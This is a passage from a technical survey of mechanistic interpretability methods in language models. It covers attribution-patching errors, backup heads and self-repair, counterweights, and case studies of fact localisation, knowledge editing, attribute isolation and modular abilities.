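where the slope (gradient) is the rate at which the score changes with the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network give estimates for every component. A wrong estimate can make a component that matters look irrelevant, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two common ways in which this happens.

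When only one key changes, a head's attention to that position follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x measures the match between query and key. Suppose x is 8 on the original input and −2 on the replacement. Attention falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But attention is saturated at x = 8, where the curve is almost flat with a slope of 0.000335, so the drop estimated from that slope is 10 × 0.000335, or about 0.003.

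Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A component can raise the score directly and lower it through later components, and the two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% would give a total of 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

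Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by repeating the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This recovered some important neurons that the ordinary estimate had ranked far too low. For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect. Even an exact total would still understate how much the separate paths matter. In the example, ablating the component changes the score by only 0.05, but deleting its direct edge to the output would change it by about 1.

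The improved method, AtP\*, can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also limit how large the missed effects could be:

1. Set aside the components that the method ranks highest, for example the top 1,024.
2. Replace the activations of random subsets of components and record how the score changes.
3. For each remaining component, compare the average change in subsets that contain it with the average in subsets that don't.
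4. Use a statistical test to find the smallest effect size that can be ruled out for all of them at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

The result is an upper limit on any missed effect, which is more informative than omitting an arrow without explanation. The limit depends on the effects of different components being roughly additive. When the test covers many prompts, the limit applies only to the average effect. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that mattered for just one name, and such a component can have a small average effect.

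Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to curvature at the changed component. They measured curvature through the whole network and found it 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two. Their remedy is to add a second-order term to the estimate:

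estimate = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²,

where δ is the change in the activation. If the second term is at least about as large as the first, they treat the estimate as unreliable.

In the attention example, the second term is about five times the first, so the check correctly raises a warning. But the corrected estimate is still only 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat around the starting point. For large changes, Zhang and Wang instead divide the change into steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimated drop is 0.95, close to the true 0.88. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

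Another approach is to compare circuits found by different methods, which the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) supports. But agreement between two gradient methods is weak evidence, since both rely on local approximations and may miss the same edges.

Measuring the effect of each edge exactly doesn't guarantee finding the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, then measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above one from outside it. The best gradient method did so 81% of the time and random rankings 44%, but exact edge ablation was right only 28% of the time. They suggest that their exact tests in general may have done worse because they used fewer examples, since the tests take so much computation. They also note that the effects of ablating edges separately may not predict the effect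 of ablating several together. This is especially likely when a network has backup heads.

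## Components that look irrelevant when removed one at a time

Tests that remove one component at a time tend to miss backups, because the remaining components are sufficient to produce the same output. Suppose components A and B both copy an input of 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating A or B alone changes nothing, but ablating both changes the output to 0. The two single tests are correct, but they show only that neither component matters while the other is working.

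Write e(S) for the effect of ablating a set of components S, measured as the drop in the network's score. The *interaction* between A and B is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

I(A, B) = e(A, B) − e(A) − e(B)

| Output | e(A) | e(B) | e(A, B) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

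The interaction between two components is positive if removing one makes the other matter more, as with a backup, and negative if it makes the other matter less, as when a task needs both.

Testing pairs isn't always enough. If a third component, C, also copies the input and any one of the three is sufficient, ablating any pair changes nothing either. The general interaction for a set T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) e(R), summed over all subsets R of T,

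where |T| is the number of components in T. For the three copies, only the term for all three together is nonzero. Computing it for k components takes 2ᵏ runs per input, and that assumes the researcher already knows which k components to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem while studying the circuit that completes a sentence with the name that occurs only once. They had found three name movers, the heads that copy the right name into the output. To check for others, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search in the ablated network and selected the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the output, calling them backup name movers. Finding these 11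 heads by testing every set of that size would have been impractical, because GPT-2 small contains about 9 × 10¹⁵ such sets.

They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer's attention or MLP output in turn.

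McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

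Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. So a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would seem to add only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the compensating response explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed.

### How partial and noisy self-repair is

Those experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They measured

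self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in many later layers across several model families, but it was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still did some damage. How much later components compensated varied widely from token to token, from barely at all to so much that the model did better without the head. Some heads had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the damage from ablating them.

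Part of the repair involves no other component. Before producing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length (LayerNorm). A head that agrees with the rest of the network makes the stream longer, so ablating it lowers the factor to S′ and amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

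Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling produces a self-repair of 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as rough.

Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons differed between prompts, so a researcher can't make one list that covers every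 prompt.

Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring for circuit research that repair is usually partial. Heads differ greatly in importance, so one that matters a lot will still stand out after losing half its apparent effect. This reasoning is less reassuring for borderline heads and for narrow tasks on which repair can be complete.

### The same head, with and without the name movers

Ablation puts an abnormal value into an otherwise normal run. A researcher can do the reverse by restoring one component to its normal value in a run on a corrupted input. If effects add up, both methods give the same result, so any gap between them shows how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

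*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) restored and ablated each head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sentences from the name task and corrupted versions with three unrelated names. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

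Restoring components one at a time can also miss relevant ones, because if a task needs two components at once, restoring either alone has no effect. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or help to detect it. All nine were among the top 26 heads when ranked by ablation, but only one was when ranked by restoration.

They also measured how some heads' effects change when the three name movers are ablated. A negative effect in the table means ablating the head makes the model favor the correct name more.

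| Head | Label | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Someone who tested head 10.2 alone could easily dismiss it. The table also shows that the original labels are imperfect, since the effect of head 10.7 changes sign, as that of head 11.2 does. Four of the eight backups behave much like name movers, but the effects of three of these four changed by at most 0.02, although one would expect them to take over. These three seem to work alongside the name movers rather than only when the name movers fail.

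The same dependence affects whole groups of heads. With the 26-head circuit intact, ablating all the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit ablated, ablating the other heads raised the logit difference by 1.08. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered it less (3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (4.75). Because the heads outside the circuit help or harm depending on whether the circuit is working, no single number can measure their importance.

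Tests on artificial networks may rarely reveal this problem. Researchers evaluate circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, there was practically no interaction between any component and the rest of the network.

### Removing a circuit to find its backups

A researcher who already has a circuit doesn't need to search through all possible sets. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove a known set S and then look for components whose importance grows. Each remaining component u receives the score

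size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact,

where "size" measures how much the network's whole output distribution changes.

Testing components one at a time in the intact network can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Suppose a network outputs max(A, B), where A = x and B = x/2, and a third unit N also equals x/2 but has no connection to the output. When x is 1, B and N have the same activation. Slightly changing or ablating either one leaves the output unchanged, because A is larger than B and N isn't connected. If we remove A, the output becomes B, so ablating B lowers the output by 0.5, while ablating N still has no effect. No score based only on a unit's activation and the effects of slightly changing or ablating it in the intact network can distinguish B from N.

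They also prove that the change in u's effect equals the sum of all the interactions between u and the members of S, including those among three or more components. If S is the name movers, GPT-2 small has 141 other heads to test. This takes 284 evaluations, with two ablations per head and two runs shared by all of them.

This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. Averaged over the eight backups, 56% of the heads ranked at or above each one were backups, compared with 10% for the best intact-network method.

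A control experiment supports the idea that these heads respond specifically to losing the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the ranking identified the backups no better than chance. In another test, they removed the name movers but held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead.

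Adding the top eight heads also made the explanation more complete. When the name movers were removed, the circuit without backups and the full network differed by 0.47 in how much they lost. Adding the eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, and choosing heads simply by the size of their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18. But removing the heads chosen by effect size changed the output quite differently from removing the documented backups, so a small gap doesn't prove that a researcher has found the right heads.

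The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, the score correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit that continues repeated text improved it more than adding random heads did. In five of the eight, it also improved the circuit more than adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same type, which is a stricter control. The researcher must also supply S, so the method can't help when the initial search has missed both a component and its backup.

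### Sufficient circuits and necessary ones

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to avoid the need for a starting circuit. They compare the problem to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, which fits the intuition that her throw broke it. The equivalent in a network is to ablate some components while pinning later ones to their normal values, so that the later ones can't compensate.

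Averaging over many choices of pinned components reverses the ranking of the name mover heads and their backups in GPT-2's name task. When the rest of the network could respond to the ablation, ablating the backups had an effect of 0.74 and ablating the name movers only 0.14. After averaging, the effects were 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

Their learning method, JuntaLearner, gives every head an adjustable score and then repeats four steps:

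1. Draw sets of heads, favouring those with high scores.
2. Ablate each set, with or without pinning some later heads.
3. Raise the scores of heads in sets whose removal damages the task most.
4. Reduce the size of the sets as training goes on.

Large sets can include both a component and its backup, and the smaller sets that follow help identify which members matter. Training on sets produced better circuits than training on single heads in all three models tested. Pinning was less consistent. Pinning every eligible head worsened the results in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more task-specific but otherwise worse.

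The learned circuits were barely better than those found by exact ablation of one head at a time. Across 15 combinations of model and task, with one setting per model, the average kill score (the damage from removing the circuit) was 0.65 for the learned circuits and 0.64 for exact ablation. Average faithfulness was 0.59 for both. This fits Rushing and Nanda's argument that partial repair usually leaves important heads visible. The clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes and exact ablation took 97 minutes.

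The comparison with another learned method, MAttr, is more informative about independence claims. MAttr looks for circuits that can do the task when everything else is ablated, whereas JuntaLearner looks for circuits whose removal stops the model from doing the task. MAttr had the higher faithfulness in eight of the 15 combinations, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in 12.

Removing a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour does nothing if the network contains a second copy, so finding a sufficient circuit doesn't show that the behaviour depends on it. A component that every task relies on may be necessary for a behaviour but unable to produce it alone, so finding a necessary component doesn't show that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

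### Repair, or an opposition that was always there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like self-repair is often the end of opposition that was already present. On this view, some components always counteract a signal, and they stop when a researcher removes it. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that a component detects the missing signal and compensates for it.

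McGrath and colleagues described two possibilities, *erasure* and true self-repair, using a toy model with the output x + f, where x normally equals the input u. In erasure, f is always −x. In true self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and switches to u when x has any other value. Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so a single ablation can't distinguish them. A series of partial ablations can, because f changes in proportion to x under erasure but jumps under self-repair.

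Ahmad and colleagues ran such a series on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They then set these neurons to a chosen dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the counterpart's value. At each dose, they measured how much later components supported the right verdict, and fitted

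contribution = own part + γλ.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, on false statements, the fit is −0.10 − 0.73λ. In the normal network (λ = 1), the neuron pushes against the right verdict by about 0.83. This effect nearly vanishes at a dose of λ = 0, and at λ = −1 the neuron pushes toward the right verdict by about 0.62. An experiment with only the first and last doses could make the neuron look like a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight*.

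Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses between them. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they audited, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for whole heads. In GPT-2's name task, they changed the dose of two name movers and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the pattern, all as counterweights, and head 10.7 was by far the strongest. This agrees with the table above, in which heads 10.7 and 11.2 work against the right name until the name movers are removed.

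This is good evidence against an abrupt switch as the usual explanation, but it doesn't establish that the relationship is a straight line. The withheld doses lay between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues report that slightly curved lines predicted the results at those doses better than straight ones. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statements, so it could still change smoothly if a component switched on at a different dose for each statement.

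The GPT-2 result is also weakened by its doses, which came from pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that interactions nearly disappear with such pairs but are large with three unrelated names. A backup like B in the max(A, B) network, which contributes nothing until A falls below half its normal value, would be easier to miss with exchanged names.

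If Ahmad and colleagues are right about a component, it already opposes the signal in the intact network, so a high-level model that omits it is wrong about the intact network too. A dormant backup, by contrast, makes no difference until something else fails. In both cases, removing the main component changes what the others contribute.

### What a claim of irrelevance has to state

The usual claim that a component u is irrelevant covers only the case in which everything else is intact. A more complete version is

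e(S together with u) − e(S) ≈ 0, for every set S in a stated list.

The usual test removes one component and leaves all the others in place. Head 10.2 looks almost irrelevant in that test, but it matters when the name movers are also removed. A claim that a component is irrelevant should also state whether later components were free to respond, because that alone changed the measured effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16.

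When testing whether a component matters, which other components to remove first depends on how someone will use the explanation. Someone who wants to delete a single head only needs to test it with the rest of the network intact. An engineer who deletes ten heads because each seemed harmless needs to know what happens when all ten are missing. Someone who disables a circuit to stop an unwanted behaviour needs to test the other components with that circuit removed, since those that could bring the behaviour back may do nothing while the circuit works. For GPT-2's name movers, testing every other head this way took fewer than 300 evaluations.

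## Cases in which separate parts were claimed

Researchers have claimed that language models represent the attributes of a city separately, look up items in a list by position alone, store each fact in a few middle layers, and use different neurons for different abilities. Each claim implies that one thing can change without affecting another, so interventions can test it.

### A city's country and its language

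A language model can name the country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude of Paris. If each attribute had its own directions in the activations, an engineer could change one attribute without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how close interpretability methods come to finding such directions. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes.

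Suppose a method proposes directions for a city's continent. The researcher runs Llama2-7B, an open language model, on "Paris is in the continent of", but overwrites those directions with their values from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". For an attribute A, the benchmark computes

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which a question about A gets the source entity's answer

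Iso(A) = share of swaps after which a question about another attribute keeps the base entity's answer, averaged over the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the isolation score and the cause score. Llama answers the selected questions correctly about 95% of the time, so a swap that does nothing would get an isolation score of about 95%, a cause score close to 0, and an overall score of about 48%.

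The best method was multi-task distributed alignment search (DAS), a version of DAS that trains for both goals at once. It scored 60.1% on entities not used in training and 65.6% on new prompts, compared with 56.5% and 57.3% for ordinary DAS. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, scored 48.6% and 46.8%, about as well as doing nothing. The table shows some of the results for unseen cities.

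| Attribute swapped | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Latitude | 63% | 53% | 48% | 91% |

Ordinary DAS found directions that change a city's country, but swapping them usually changed other attributes too. Multi-task training greatly reduced these side effects, but the swaps then changed the country less often.

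An isolation score of 83% does not rule out a complete failure to separate two attributes. A city has five attributes besides its country, so country directions that always changed the language but never changed the other four would still score 80%. Huang and colleagues could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, even with multi-task training. They could separate language from continent.

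The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods tested, which suggests that the difficulty lies in Llama rather than in any one method. But all five search for neurons or linear directions, so they can't rule out a nonlinear separation. The result also depends on the layer. For the country directions, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

The link between country and language has two possible explanations. Llama may compute a city's language partly from its country, in which case a high-level model with no arrow between them is wrong. Or it may retrieve both from the city's name and store them in overlapping directions, so that changing one disturbs the other even though neither is computed from the other. The benchmark doesn't distinguish these explanations. Under either one, an engineer who edits Llama to place Paris in Japan should expect it to start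 generating text saying that Parisians speak Japanese.

Isolating an attribute can also mean capturing it less well. Multi-task DAS produced the alignment for a city's language that scored only 14.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that the search kept language apart from the other attributes by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters, such as English and Spanish. There was already a hint of this in 2024, when, on new prompts, the language directions scored 90% on isolation but changed the language only 20% of the time.

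### Looking up an item in a list

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to connect Ann with pie. The prevailing explanation was that the model identifies pie as being in the second group and then retrieves the person from that group. On this account, once the model has determined the position, the food mentioned in the question has no further effect.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this claim against two alternatives. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model carries forward the item in the question and finds the group that contains it. In the *reflexive* mechanism, it carries forward a pointer to the answer itself. Such a pointer is useful because attention doesn't reach later text, so the activations at "Ann" can't contain the word "pie" that comes after it. A model asked who loves pie therefore can't find Ann by looking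 for "pie" at her position.

They designed pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. The base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the source into the base, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

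| Mechanism | What the swap carries over | Answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the swap has no effect) | – | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, position almost fully determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the predicted position, as if the model represented position only roughly. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

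Most of the strong evidence for the positional account came from lists of two or three groups, where nearly every group is first or last. Studies of lists with seven groups had found only a weak fit. The account was therefore roughly right for the lists researchers had tested most, but wrong in general.

The reflexive mechanism needed a further check, because copying a pointer to "pie" and copying the answer "pie" lead to the same output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the base. After the swap, the model did not output "cod". This would be expected if the swap carried a pointer, which would have nothing to point to in the base. When they made the swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did output "cod".

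They then combined the mechanisms in one causal model, which gives each item i the score

w_pos × (bell curve centred on the position) + w_lex × [i is the lexical choice] + w_ref × [i is the reflexive choice].

The bracketed terms are 1 if true and 0 if false. The bell curve is wider for positions in the middle of the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on where their choices are. The table shows how closely this model and simpler ones agree with Gemma-2-2b on a task about music, averaged over questions about the first, second and third item in a group. Agreement is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it is 1 if two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

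| Causal model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Position only, exact (the prevailing view) | 0.44 |

The old model did worse than one that treats every item as equally likely, in large part because it put all its probability on a single item. Spreading that probability over a bell curve raises the agreement from 0.44 to 0.76. The remaining gap, from 0.76 to 0.95, is due to the false independence claim that only position matters.

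The new model also includes an independence claim, because adding the three terms implies that none of them affects the strength of the others. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the lexical signal gets stronger when its choice is close to the position and weaker when it is close to the reflexive choice. The agreement of 0.95 shows that leaving out these effects does little harm on average, but each distribution compared is an average over 150 swaps, so predictions for single prompts could be much worse.

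Li and colleagues reached the same diagnosis without comparing positions by hand. Their partition method looks for groups of inputs that can be swapped successfully. They applied it to the positional account in Gemma-2-2b with lists of ten groups, and only 24% of input pairs could be swapped in both directions. The method found a large group that consisted mostly of questions about the first three positions and the last one. A rule that selected those four positions was 90% accurate, and a classifier that used the model's internal features was 98% accurate.

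These scores are stronger evidence than the similar scores for English-speaking cities. If the four positions are equally common, about three quarters of the pairs involve different positions, and in those pairs the swap succeeds only if it changes the answer. The positional account therefore still holds, but only for the ends of the list.

### Where a network stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed that models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers. They used a method called *causal tracing*:

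1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. With the MLPs frozen at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the information from those layers had to pass through later MLPs.

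They then built an editing method, *ROME*, on this finding. It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which holds the model's information about that subject. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, ROME finds a value v\* that makes the model output "Paris", then edits W so that Wk = v\* while changing the table's other entries as little as possible. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where tracing had located them.

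In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether editing a fact works better at the layers where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each at several layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where the standard methods edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

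In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing had little to explain, however, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last. The result is more convincing because it also held for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

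Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose only layer 15 stores the location of the Space Needle, and it adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 5 add 8 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even though the original fact is still stored only in layer 15.

This refutes the idea that successful editing shows where a fact was stored. It weakens the original hypothesis less, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the subject's last token. The parts of the claim about component type and token therefore survived, but tracing failed as a way to choose which layer to edit.

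### Later evidence on locating and editing

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes an even clearer case involving truthfulness. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting the activations of these heads made Alpaca more truthful, and doing the same to random heads had much less effect.

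Training the best possible edit for each set of heads removed the difference between selected and random heads. Random sets then often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the layers. Even a single head could be enough, since 5 of the 24 chosen at random did as well. The original comparison had favoured the selected heads because it used a weak edit derived from the same activations as the selection.

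Where tracing locates a fact also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 12, 16 or 20 for different wordings. These are only a few examples, but *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a systematic version of the effect. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while particular instances of the rule had theirs in layers 13 to 15. Editing only one of these places may change the stated rule without changing its applications.

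Later work has supported the broader region more than the exact layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested models that fill in masked words in any order instead of from left to right. Tracing again identified early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, though the effect was weaker and more spread out. Edits worked best in a range of layers that partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them. Because restoring one MLP has little effect, they restored several neighbouring layers at a time, which limits how precisely tracing can locate anything.

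One apparent exception comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures, by less than half a percentage point on three and by about 4 points on the fourth. But the last layers are a weak alternative (ROME also did worst at the last layer of GPT-J), so the comparison doesn't show that tracing beats a sensible fixed choice of layers.

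Location can still matter. In the Space Needle example, the old fact remains at layer 15 after the edit, and an attacker might recover it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance where a model would store its facts. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, who were divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could update only that group's 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random.

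They then applied methods for *unlearning*, or removing selected knowledge from a trained model. Existing methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the right weights, even a simple method erased the details and resisted these attacks. So although edits at many different places in a model can change its answer, removing the knowledge lastingly may depend on finding the right place.

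Boglioni and colleagues created the separation themselves, and an ordinary model may not store its facts so separately. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods, models that stored knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

### Different neurons for different abilities

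*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim, which is about whole abilities. The human brain has partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic, reasoning about other minds and reasoning about physical objects. The paper argues that language models develop a similar division without anyone building it in.

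They used 46 tasks from these four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate how much every MLP neuron contributes to the difference, and kept the top 0.1%. They measured the overlap between two tasks as

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set.

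The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

The overlap of 3.0% between tasks in different domains is small, but two random sets of 0.1% of the neurons would have an overlap of only about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains therefore share around 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. (The ratio would be lower if one drew the random sets from the middle and late layers, where most of the selected neurons are.) Two tasks in the same domain have an overlap of 12.9%, which means they share only about 23% of their top neurons.

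The measure also misses some of what the tasks share. Because attribution patching registers only changes in activation, a neuron with the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if the model can't add without it. The overlap count therefore leaves out general-purpose neurons of this kind.

As a control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but these were not separate from one another. This is evidence that the separation of the four domains in the other models doesn't simply reflect their different vocabularies, since GPT-2 also represents the meanings of words about people and objects. But GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models and differs from them in many other ways, so a model of similar size to theirs that had not learned to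 reason would be a better control.

### Low overlap and independence

Even an overlap of zero would not establish independence, because changing one unit can change another, as changing N₁ can change N₂ in the AND network. Complete overlap does not establish dependence either. Suppose two neurons hold a + b and a − b, and one task uses a while the other uses b. Both tasks rely on both neurons, so the overlap is 100%, but an engineer can still raise a by 1 without changing b by raising both neurons by 1.

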